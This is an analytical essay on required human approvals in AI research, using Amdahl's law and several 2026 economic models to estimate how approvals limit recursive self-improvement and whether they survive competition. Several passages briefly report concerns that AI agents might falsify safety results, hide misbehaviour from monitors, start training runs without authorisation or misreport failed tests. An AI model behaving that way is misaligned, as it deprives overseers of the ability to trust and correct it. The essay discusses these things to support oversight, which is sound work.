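# Human approvals kept in AI research by choice: how much they slow it and whether they last

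## What a required approval is, and how it differs from work AI cannot do

Companies that build AI models now use those models to do much of that work. Suppose an AI system at one such company has prepared a large training run. A training run produces a new model or trains an existing one further, and a large one can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks. The system has picked the data, written and tested the code, tried the recipe at small scale and estimated the cost. Everything is ready by two in the morning, but the run can't start while the head of research is asleep, because the company's rules require her to approve any run of that size.

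The system could start the run itself, and its judgement about whether the run is safe and worth the money might be as good as hers. She decides because the company wants a person to decide. Her step is a *required approval*, which is a step that a person must perform because of policy, distrust or law, although an AI system could do it. Much of what people still do in AI research stays with them because of a *capability gap*, which means that AI systems cannot yet do the work well enough.

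Capability gaps shrink as models improve. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, measured one such gap. Anthropic's staff deliberately picked 129 moments from real working sessions at which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A gap in research judgement therefore remains, but it is narrowing without anyone having to decide that it should.

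When an approval is required, the head of research would still have to say yes even if a model won every one of those comparisons, until someone with authority over the rule changed it. A forecaster can estimate when a capability gap will close by extending a trend line, though the trend may not hold. To forecast the end of a required approval, she has to ask who can change the rule and what they would gain by it.

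A required approval is easy to confuse with work AI cannot do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task and a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs"; at level 5, it works with little or no human involvement. A task can be rated 4 because the AI still makes mistakes or because a rule requires someone to approve the output, and the rating doesn't show which reason applies.

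In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) separate what AI can do from what it is allowed to do across the whole US economy. They had language models rate 23,850 pieces of work separately for the reasoning involved, the physical handling involved, and the rules about who may do it. They estimate that 40.2% of working time goes to tasks that are within AI's reach, need no physical work and face no professional or legal barrier. For another 19.6%, there is such a barrier. These percentages are rough because they depend on how well the models rated the work and take today's occupations as given.

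### Four kinds of approval and three grounds for them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers keep permission lists of what AI systems may do on their own and what needs human approval or review. Four kinds of entry on such a list matter most for the pace of research.

The opening case involves the approval of a large training run. Approving one commits a great deal of money, and the resulting model may have abilities that nobody has tested. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while staff did smaller runs and evaluations, checked the safeguards and looked for more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

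In a safety review, someone judges whether the evidence about a system is good enough for the next step, such as wider use inside the company or release to the public. Developers can present that evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Security decisions concern access, including who may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which machines the model may run on, and whether an AI agent may reach the internet. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required staff to run the model in higher-security research environments.

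Unlike the others, legal accountability is more a position someone holds than a task someone does. A person or company answers to a regulator or court if the model does harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has separate sections on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable and on who is responsible for managing risk.

Any of these approvals can rest on company policy, distrust of the AI systems, or law, and often on more than one of these. OpenAI (2026) presented its governance framework as showing how its practices match emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The company's Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond what current law requires. Those practices depend on management continuing to want them.

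Distrust is a different reason to require human approval. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents may develop goals their developers did not intend and then falsify the results of safety experiments to hide them. They therefore advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling justification for trusting those systems. They want this in place before AI agents automate most internal research and engineering, which they define as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

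How a required approval ends depends on why it is required. If it is company policy, managers can revoke it in an afternoon. If it is required by statute, a legislature has to amend the law, which Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect to take 5 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for a professional standard. Their figures are for licensed occupations such as medicine, and AI research does not require a licence. An approval based on distrust ought to end when there is good evidence that the system deserves trust, but it can also end because people stop worrying.

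### Two cases on the border

Suppose an AI system reviews safety evidence and is right more often than the best human reviewers, but nobody can verify this. Is the human check then a choice, or does it fill a capability gap?

If nobody can check an AI reviewer's verdicts, there is a decent argument for calling that a capability gap, because part of a reviewer's job is to give other people grounds for confidence, and accuracy alone does not do that. But the developer could hand the review to AI tomorrow and still get verdicts, and nothing would visibly break. With an ordinary capability gap, a company that hands the work over too early gets crashed runs and bad code, and takes the work back.

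A more capable model would not obviously help either. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and Chan and colleagues point out that when AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, it becomes hard to tell whether safety is improving. On balance, the check counts as a required approval because it rests on distrust. It ends when people decide to end it, whether or not they wait for evidence that the AI can be trusted. But research can supply that evidence, so technical work could remove the reason for this check in a way it could not for an approval required by statute.

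Accountability also complicates the definition. A required approval is supposed to be something an AI system could do, but no court can fine or jail an AI system. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put acts such as sworn testimony, judicial sentencing and giving informed consent in a separate category. They argue that these acts need a person by definition, because their force comes from somebody accepting moral or legal accountability for them. Even a corporation counts as a person only in part, since it can own property but cannot give sworn testimony. They also cite a rabbi's ruling from the early eighteenth century that a golem, an artificial man able to act and speak, does not count towards the ten people required for communal prayer, regardless of how well it can pray.

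Approving a training run is not much like testifying, though. The law could hold the company liable, since a court can fine it, without requiring any individual to look at a particular run. Where the law does require an individual's signature, signing takes seconds. An AI system can do all the analysis beforehand, and the same authors read the rules in most licensed occupations as governing who signs off, not which tools that person uses. So machines can take over the analysis but, under present law, not the liability. A better model won't change this, so accountability belongs among the required approvals. How much time it takes depends on whether the person who is liable insists on reading before she signs.

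### From idea to release

Epoch AI sorts its tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI has used the same six to classify the work its researchers hand to coding agents. The training run from the opening case passes through all of them.

A research project begins with a decision that it is worth doing and deserves a share of the company's chips. People make that decision today, at least partly because AI is not yet good enough at it. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what coding agents write. People also often steer the work later on. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeeded involved at least one human intervention. This steering should become less common as the agents improve.

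Design turns the idea into a specification, and the build phase turns the specification into code and datasets. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and human review of code has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes too, and in a retrospective test it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. Human review is a mixed case, since reviewers may stay partly because the tool misses bugs and partly because the company wants a person to look.

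A small experiment can start as soon as its code works, but a large run also needs the head of research's approval. That requirement does little if agents can get around it, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to have tools that detect agents starting training runs without authorisation. Runs also have to be watched for failures while they are under way, and OpenAI's researchers increasingly give that job to agents.

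Analysis of the finished model feeds into the safety review. Epoch AI counts public deployment as part of running a model, so the work returns to that phase for release, which involves the safety review, the security decisions and the question of who is legally responsible. Communication mostly means telling colleagues what happened, but Clymer and colleagues would add a duty to tell the home government quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk.

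This route requires few approvals, and they come when a project is about to get much bigger or be released. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement of its own, in which people choose what to work on and which results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### What a small human share does to the total

Even a few steps can matter a great deal, because the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speedup of the whole. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic uses it to explain why code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing the code.

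Let a piece of research originally take one unit of time, and let h be the share of that time that stays human. AI does the remaining share, 1 − h, and does it s times faster, so that this part now takes (1 − h)/s. The speedup S, which is the old duration divided by the new one, is then

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose human steps take 5 days of a 100-day project (h = 5%), and AI does the rest 100 times faster (s = 100). The other 95 days shrink to 0.95 while the human steps still take 5, so the project takes 5.95 days. That is a speedup of about 17, and the human steps now fill 84% of the project. If AI becomes ten times faster again (s = 1,000), the speedup rises only to 19.6, and it cannot exceed 1/h, which is 20, however large s becomes.

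The formula gives the same limit whether humans do the remaining work because AI can't or because a rule requires their approval, but the two kinds of work differ over time. Suppose, for illustration, that capability gaps account for 15% of the original time and required approvals for 5%. Then h is 20% and the speedup cannot exceed 5x. As better models gradually close the gaps, h falls to 5% and the ceiling rises to 20x. It stays there until somebody changes a rule or finds a way to approve things faster.

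The formula's result depends heavily on the assumptions that the human steps take as long as they did before and that all other work waits for them. If other work continues while the head of research reads the proposal, her approval may not be on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets how long the whole project takes. In that case, it doesn't delay the project. The formula also leaves out the time a request spends waiting for an answer, and what happens when the cycle repeats over several generations of models.

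### The Beijing statement of 2024

The explicit demand for human approval goes back to the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. It was held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

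The result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its first red line rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so the training run in the opening case would need human approval. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. OpenAI, which is working towards an automated AI researcher, wrote in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

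The words "and assistance" mean that people must do some of the work as well as approve it. A developer that followed the full wording would keep people doing some of the research even after AI could do all of it, and h would be larger than if only approvals were required.

The statement is not binding. The scientists asked governments to register AI models and training runs above thresholds of computing power or capability, which would at least let a regulator know a run exists. They did not specify what an approver has to know or do, and a year later Clymer and colleagues found the criteria for meaningful approval still unclear.

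People who accept these definitions can still disagree about how much required approvals slow AI research. One view is that approvals cap the speedup however good the AI becomes, as h does in the formula. The opposing view is that approvals add little time because they are few and short and can happen alongside other work.

The other dispute is over whether the approvals will last. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect competitive pressure to drive developers to automate their workflows as rapidly as they can, even if they dislike the resulting loss of oversight. Taken further, this view implies that competition will remove the approvals. Others hold that law, liability and commitments between developers can keep the approvals in place. The two disputes are connected, because a company gains far more on its rivals by dropping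 an approval that takes a month than by dropping one that takes an hour.

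## The view that required approvals cap the speedup

The case for a cap rests on the difference between a required approval and a gap in AI capability. A common reply to arguments from Amdahl's law is that AI will learn to do the remaining work too. That reply has some force when a project waits on researchers because they have better taste in experiments, since a model with better taste would remove the delay. It has no force against a required approval, which stays in place however capable the model is. Even a quick approval can cap the speedup if it takes the same time while every other step gets faster.

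### Why the last few per cent matter so much

Amdahl's formula, S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s), gives the following speedups for different human shares h and AI speeds s.

| Human share of the original time (h) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
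| 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, AI is 1,000 times faster than people at whatever it does. Research goes only twice as fast when AI does half the work, five times as fast when it does 80%, and 91 times as fast when it does 99%. Handing over the last 1% multiplies the speedup by another eleven. A graph of speedup against the automated share is therefore nearly flat until near the end, where it climbs almost vertically. Making AI faster barely raises the speedup in the flat part, as the top rows show.

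A company that has automated 80% of the work may reasonably expect most of the speedup to come later, as the remaining capability gaps close. But if its rules permanently reserve 1% of the original time for people, the company will stop at 91 times the old pace instead of 1,000. Ten years of research would then take 40 days instead of less than four, though even that would be an enormous change from the old pace.

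### From shares to delays

Shares are an awkward way to describe approvals. Nobody decides that the head of research should take up 1% of a project. She takes two days because she has to read the proposal, ask questions and find a free hour with the security team. It is simpler to count the days:

T = W/s + k·d

Here T is the project's duration and W is the number of days its work would take at the old speed. AI does that work s times faster. The project needs k approvals, one after another, and each adds d days of waiting between request and answer.

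Suppose a project has 180 days of work and three approvals: one to start the training run, one to let staff use the new model and one to release it. Each approval takes two days, so the project originally takes 186 days. If AI does the work 10 times faster, the work takes 18 days and the approvals still take 6, for a total of 24 days and a speedup of about 7.8 times. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the project takes 7.8 days and the speedup is about 24 times. The speedup can never exceed 31 times, because the six days of waiting remain even if the work takes no time.

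Approvals took 3% of the original project's time. Their share rises to a quarter when s is 10 and to 77% when s is 100. As s goes from 10 to 100, the AI becomes ten times faster, but the project becomes only about three times faster.

These numbers depend heavily on d. Halving the wait to one day nearly doubles the ceiling, which is why people who think approvals slow research only a little look for ways to shorten them or overlap them with other work. Dropping approvals also saves a larger share of the total time as s grows, from 6 days out of 24 to 6 out of 7.8, which matters for whether approvals would last under competition.

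Refusals add to the delay. If the approver sends back one request in four and the team has to ask again, the average approval takes 2.7 days instead of 2. This lowers the ceiling from 31 to below 24, even without counting the time spent fixing what she objected to.

### When each generation builds the next

Recursive self-improvement is a chain of such projects. Suppose each generation would take 180 days at the original speed of research, and each one doubles that speed for the next. The first takes 180 days, the second 90, the third 45, and so on. Without approvals, all the generations together fit into 360 days, however many there are. No real process could continue like this forever, but the calculation shows why some people expect an explosion once AI can do the whole job.

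Now add three approvals of two days to each generation.

| Generation | Days of work | Days with approvals | Total days so far, without approvals | Total days so far, with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 186 | 180 | 186 |
| 3 | 45 | 51 | 315 | 333 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 349 | 379 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 354 | 390 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 359 | 407 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 360 | 420 |

The six-day wait for approval adds only 3% to the first generation, but from the sixth generation onwards it takes longer than the work itself. With approvals, the first ten generations take about 420 days instead of 360, and each later one takes at least six days, however fast the AI has become. Anyone who watched only the first year would conclude that approvals barely slow the research.

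The approvals delay progress and also limit how much it can accelerate. Each doubling would otherwise come sooner than the last, but with the approvals, doublings settle at about one every six days. That is still about sixty a year, which is too fast for any institution to follow. To hold research to one doubling a quarter, the approvals would have to take about three months per generation.

The example depends on several assumptions that could easily fail. One is that every doubling is equally hard, but research often gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Another is that AI can speed up all 180 days, including the time that chips spend computing, which leaves approvals as the only limit. If 30 of those days are computation that cannot be shortened, the maximum speedup for a single project is 6 times without approvals and 5.2 times with them, so removing the approvals would gain very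 little.

The example also assumes that everyone stops work until the answer comes and that the wait is always two days. AI could shorten the wait by preparing the evidence better, but more capable systems could also give the approver more to check. If each generation adds 20% to the time she needs, the six days become 31 by the tenth generation, and the first ten generations take about 515 days. After that, each generation takes longer than the one before. An approver who insists on checking everything would therefore cap the speedup much more tightly than a fixed delay would.

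### The delay in two models from September 2026

Economists have begun to model more parts of the same loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their answer uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%.

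Two loops drive progress in their basic model. Existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new ones, with an elasticity p. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, with an elasticity m, and more capable AI helps to find further algorithms, with an elasticity q. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if

p + q·m > 1

An extension of the model covers the case where people remain necessary. If AI can help with only some parts of research, human labour becomes scarce relative to everything else, and q falls as AI models improve. How fast it falls depends on how well AI can substitute for people.

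Under the delay formula, making the AI 1% faster in the 180-day project raises the pace of research by 0.75% when s is 10, 0.23% when s is 100 and 0.03% when s is 1,000. As q approaches zero, the condition can hold only if p alone exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that p has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. In their terms, a fixed approval delay would therefore eventually end self-sustaining acceleration, though research could still move very fast.

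However, the labour shortage they have in mind is mostly a gap in AI capability, such as a lack of taste. They bring up required approvals when defining their terms, noting that research can be automatable without being automated because regulation or slow adoption may keep people in the work. They also say that politics could stop an acceleration that is technically possible. Their evidence includes local opposition that ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in early 2026, but this restricts the supply of chips rather than decisions inside a developer. Required approvals depend on the choice of whether to automate, which they leave to future research.

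They also estimate how close AI is to the threshold today, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Using rough figures for recent years, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Estimates at that time of how much AI helped engineers varied and did not clearly exceed zero. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain comes to about 9% a point.

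The authors think even 9% is probably too high, because the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the figure to rise. In a short note for METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The 9% is little help in judging the effect of approvals, because it combines everything that limits AI's contribution. For most of those months, AI could not have done the research alone even if every rule had allowed it.

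Time itself plays a larger part in the work of Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev asks whether a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next cycle or fades away. The answer depends on a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ·a/σ

In this formula, a measures how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives evaluation, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains amplify when R is above 1.

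The delay τ is the time between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. It does not appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect whether gains amplify, but it does limit how quickly they do. As the rate of research rises, the growth rate of a small gain approaches (ln R)/τ. With R at 2, the gain can double no faster than once every τ, however much research effort is added. The example with doublings every six days has the same limit in simpler form.

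Burtsev sets τ at half a year for the main scenarios, as a plausible value rather than a measured one. Six days of approvals would add about 3% to a half-year cycle. If the rest of the cycle shrank to six days, the same approvals would double its length to 12 days.

Human review could also stop self-amplification altogether, rather than only slow it, by lowering χ, the share of the benefit that gets through the pipeline. Burtsev notes that review may become a bottleneck as the volume of research rises. Suppose a/σ is 3. If half of the benefit gets through, R is 1.5 and gains amplify. If a backlog of unreviewed results cuts that share to 30%, R is 0.9 and gains fade. A reviewer who can handle only ten requests a week could cause such a backlog, while a two-day wait for each answer would only slow the loop. But Burtsev allows for a high χ with substantial human participation, as long as people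 evaluate and integrate the results efficiently.

One of Burtsev's own scenarios counts against the cap. With the strongest feedback of the four, AI goes from an illustrative threshold for general intelligence to one for superintelligence in 0.45 years, slightly less than the half-year delay. The parameters are invented, but whatever their values, a delay between cycles does not limit how much AI can achieve within a cycle. If a single approved project can produce an enormous advance, a wait before the next one offers little protection.

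### When checking grows with the work

All this treats an approval as a wait of some length. An approver who reads what she approves faces a different problem, because larger projects give her more to read. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models human effort in this way. A task consists of E small decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably guess what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, verify the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. Each of these jobs grows in proportion to the task, so total human effort is

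H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing. Better AI makes the numbers in the bracket smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. That stops only when all four numbers reach zero, and then the effort no longer depends on the size of the task. Liang finds nothing in between, such as effort that grows with the square root of the task, and considers this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

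The novel fraction ν is a capability gap. The verification cost is harder to classify, since Liang ties it to how far people trust the AI. In one set of simulations, people still spend 0.06 units of effort per decision when the AI infers 99% of what they want, and 0.05 of that goes to verification. The simulations only work out the consequences of the assumptions, as Liang says, but they illustrate the cap view. Once AI has closed nearly the whole gap, most of the remaining human effort is checking, and it continues for as long as somebody insists on it.

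Liang's result rests on five assumptions. The first is that decisions are roughly independent, though one high-level choice may settle hundreds of lower-level ones. The second is that each decision is either novel or routine. The third is that people must inspect output to verify it, though automated tests or formal proofs can sometimes do this instead. The fourth is that people know what they want before they start. The fifth is that the AI learns nothing during the task. If it did learn, the effort of specifying the task might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size, and Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the framework to fail.

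For AI research, the assumption about inspection looks the most doubtful, because a machine can score much of the work. At each model release, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks, so nobody has to read every attempt. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times by April 2026. Liang accepts that human effort need not grow with the task when people can state the whole goal in advance and a machine can check the result.

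No comparable score exists for whether a new model is safe to release, so Liang's proportional checking time fits a safety review better than it fits research on making code faster. Even in a safety review, the approver can keep to her two days by reading a summary of fixed length however large the project gets, or she can read the evidence and take longer each time. More careful checking therefore lowers the cap on the speedup.

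### Code review as a test

The best evidence so far that people hold up work AI has made faster comes from software. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. That is a cautious count of code that went into production. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

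Human review became a bottleneck because there was more new code than reviewers could handle, even if they worked as quickly as before. Anthropic did not report how long changes wait for review, so its account does not give a value for h or d.

The human reviewers may not be filling a capability gap. In the test on past claude.ai incidents, Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs, but Anthropic's engineers had missed all of them. The test shows that the tool adds something to human checking, but not which is the better reviewer. Finding that out would require giving both the same changes, including ones that never caused an incident.

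The later practice of Anthropic's Claude Code team is more informative. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code and that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. This weakens the argument that people review the code because they understand it better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team now combines automated checks with AI review and asks for human approval according to risk. The team aims to spend less time on manual review without causing more faults. If it succeeds, human review of low-risk changes had become a required approval before the team changed its rule, because AI could already have done it. Human review of risky changes could still be either a required approval or work that people do better.

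*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study that extends beyond AI companies. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. It used the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

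Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but their releases rose by only 30%. Pull requests, in which a developer submits changes for others to review, rose by 150%, nearly as much as commits. Most of the gain was therefore lost between submitting changes and releasing software, the stage where people review, merge and decide what to ship.

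Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI output replaces human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human effort, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. For illustration, give code X and human effort H equal weight at one stage. The output is then

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

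If X rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so beyond that point faster coding can add almost nothing to the stage's output. People who hold the cap view expect the same to happen in AI research.

The gap between commits and releases has other possible causes, though. Developers may put more changes into each release. They may also have little reason to release more, since total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces the study covered, even though the number of new apps went up. The data are observational and leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

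The study doesn't isolate the effect of required approvals either. Projects usually want a person to review a pull request before merging it, but that may be because AI code still contains mistakes. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if AI writes better code that needs less review, or takes over more of the later stages. Both changes would come from more capable models, so much of the bottleneck they measured would probably disappear as models improve, while a required approval would remain.

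Evidence from inside companies also suggests that review is the bottleneck. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, cites a study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, as support for the claim that developers now produce code faster than they can read it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and has an interest in that answer.

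Yet 47% of the respondents in Kerner's report said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated code as thoroughly as code written by people. Many organisations seem to be handing review to AI before anyone has shown that the capability gap is closed. Code review is easy to give up because a company can start with the changes that matter least. Approvals of large training runs are harder to give up gradually, because there are fewer of them and none concerns a small change.

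## The view that required approvals cost little time

Someone who wants people to keep the final word can accept this arithmetic and still expect approvals to add little time. The company chooses how many approvals to require and has considerable influence over how long each one takes. With AI 100 times faster, the 180-day project took 7.8 days, six of which were spent waiting. A company in a hurry can cut most of that waiting and still keep the right to say no.

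### Asking less often

Most approvals people give AI agents today are for small actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that uses rules to handle most of these without a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do, then blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. In AI research, a gate like this would let small experiments start without approval, and the head of research would approve only large runs. If the gate misjudged an action, it could block harmless work or allow dangerous work.

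Batching also reduces the number of decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a system that bundles related actions into one request, so the user gets fewer prompts but can still see each action. This saves the approver's attention more than it saves time. If the head of research decides on all large runs at a weekly meeting, a request waits three and a half days on average, longer than the AI needs for the whole project.

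Approval in advance saves more time. The same paper describes systems in which a person approves a plan once and the agent carries it out without further prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that asks a person only if it is not confident of success, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own. For training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and each decision covers a whole run.

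Approval in advance could leave only one of the example's three approvals delaying research. When the head of research approves the run, she can also approve staff use of the new model if it passes certain tests. The public release still needs its own approval, but the next round of research can start without it, because researchers need the model only inside the company. One two-day wait remains, so the project takes 3.8 days and the speedup rises from 24 times to 49 times.

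However, she must decide about the model before it exists. The tests she names will cover only the dangers she thought of, and a new model may have abilities that nobody expected. She therefore needs a rule that sends the decision back to her when something surprising turns up, and then the second wait returns.

When many decisions are similar, people can check a sample afterward, so nobody has to wait for the review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the term asynchronous oversight for this kind of periodic review of logs or audits. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of the agents' experiments, a fault that occurs in 22 of them has a 90% chance of appearing in the sample, while a fault that occurs once has a 10% chance. Sampling is suited to finding repeated faults, such as agents that keep misreporting failed tests, but it can't replace a decision about one very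 large run.

### Waiting less

Work can continue while a request is pending. If one day of the project's other work is done during the two-day wait, the approval adds only one day. The project then takes 2.8 days, a speedup of about 66 times.

A full day of overlap would be hard to achieve, though, because the project contains only 1.8 days of AI work at this speed, and more than half of it would have to be independent of the approver's answer. Agents could write the monitoring code and prepare the evaluations during the wait, for example. If AI became ten times faster again, all the work would take 0.18 days. Even if all of it fitted into the wait, the project would still take two days, a speedup of 93 times. The company can use the spare time for other projects, which keeps its total output up but does not finish this project any sooner.

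To go further, the company has to shorten the wait itself. Suppose the head of research needs six hours with the evidence, and the other 42 hours go on queues, sleep and requests for missing results. AI can help with the missing results. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which agents check their work before they report it. Tool failures and important changes of plan trigger one check. Carrying out a plan triggers another, as does a session with ten tool calls or five minutes of running time. The agent then corrects the work, asks a question or reports a conclusion and its limits. An approver who gets such a report should have less to send back.

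A rota of people with authority to decide would cover requests made at night. OpenAI already has a rule for alarms that seems to need one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Stopping is easier to decide quickly than starting, since a mistaken pause only loses time. The monitoring behind the alerts also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, even when nobody has to wait for a decision.

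With both improvements, the approval takes six hours and the project 2.05 days, a speedup of 91 times. Without any approvals it would be 103 times. (That exceeds 100 because the original project included six days of waiting.)

Faster projects also send requests more often. Ten projects of this kind would give reviewers about 29 hours of reading a day, which would fill the working days of nearly four people. A company that spends billions on chips can afford four reviewers, or forty, but it also has to find enough people with the knowledge and standing to refuse a request. If it doesn't, requests will queue up again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

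### Why the share of human tasks says little about delay

Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks and people do 30 of them. They read samples of logs, write up results and check finished experiments while AI carries on with the next step. If there are enough people to finish this work before the AI finishes its own, they add no time. In a second project of 100 tasks, people do one task, approving the training run, and everything else waits two days for them. The second project is slower, although people do only 1% of its tasks.

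Human tasks delay research only if they lie on the critical path, the sequence of dependent steps that determines the total time. Amdahl's formula gives the right speedup when h is the human share of the time on that path, but a wrong one when h is the human share of tasks or working hours. Epoch AI's task ratings therefore can't show how long people delay the research. If AI did 95% of the tasks, the remaining 5% might add months or no time.

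However, the critical path can change as AI gets faster. A half-day check that runs alongside 18 days of AI work doesn't delay the project, but once AI can do that work in four hours, the project has to wait for the check. The company has to keep finding ways to move such tasks off the critical path.

### When computing takes most of the time

Suppose 60 of the 180 days are machine time, when the chips are computing and the work can't be sped up. At s = 100, the other 120 days shrink to 1.2. The cycle takes 61.2 days without approvals and 67.2 days with three two-day approvals, so the approvals lengthen it by about 10%. If none of the 180 days were machine time, the approvals would make the cycle more than four times as long.

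| Approvals | Days if AI speeds up everything | Speedup | Days with 60 days of machine time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, two days each | 7.8 | 24 | 67.2 | 2.8 |
| One, two days | 3.8 | 49 | 63.2 | 2.9 |
| One, two days, half overlapped | 2.8 | 66 | 62.2 | 3.0 |
| One, six hours | 2.05 | 91 | 61.5 | 3.0 |
| None | 1.8 | 103 | 61.2 | 3.0 |

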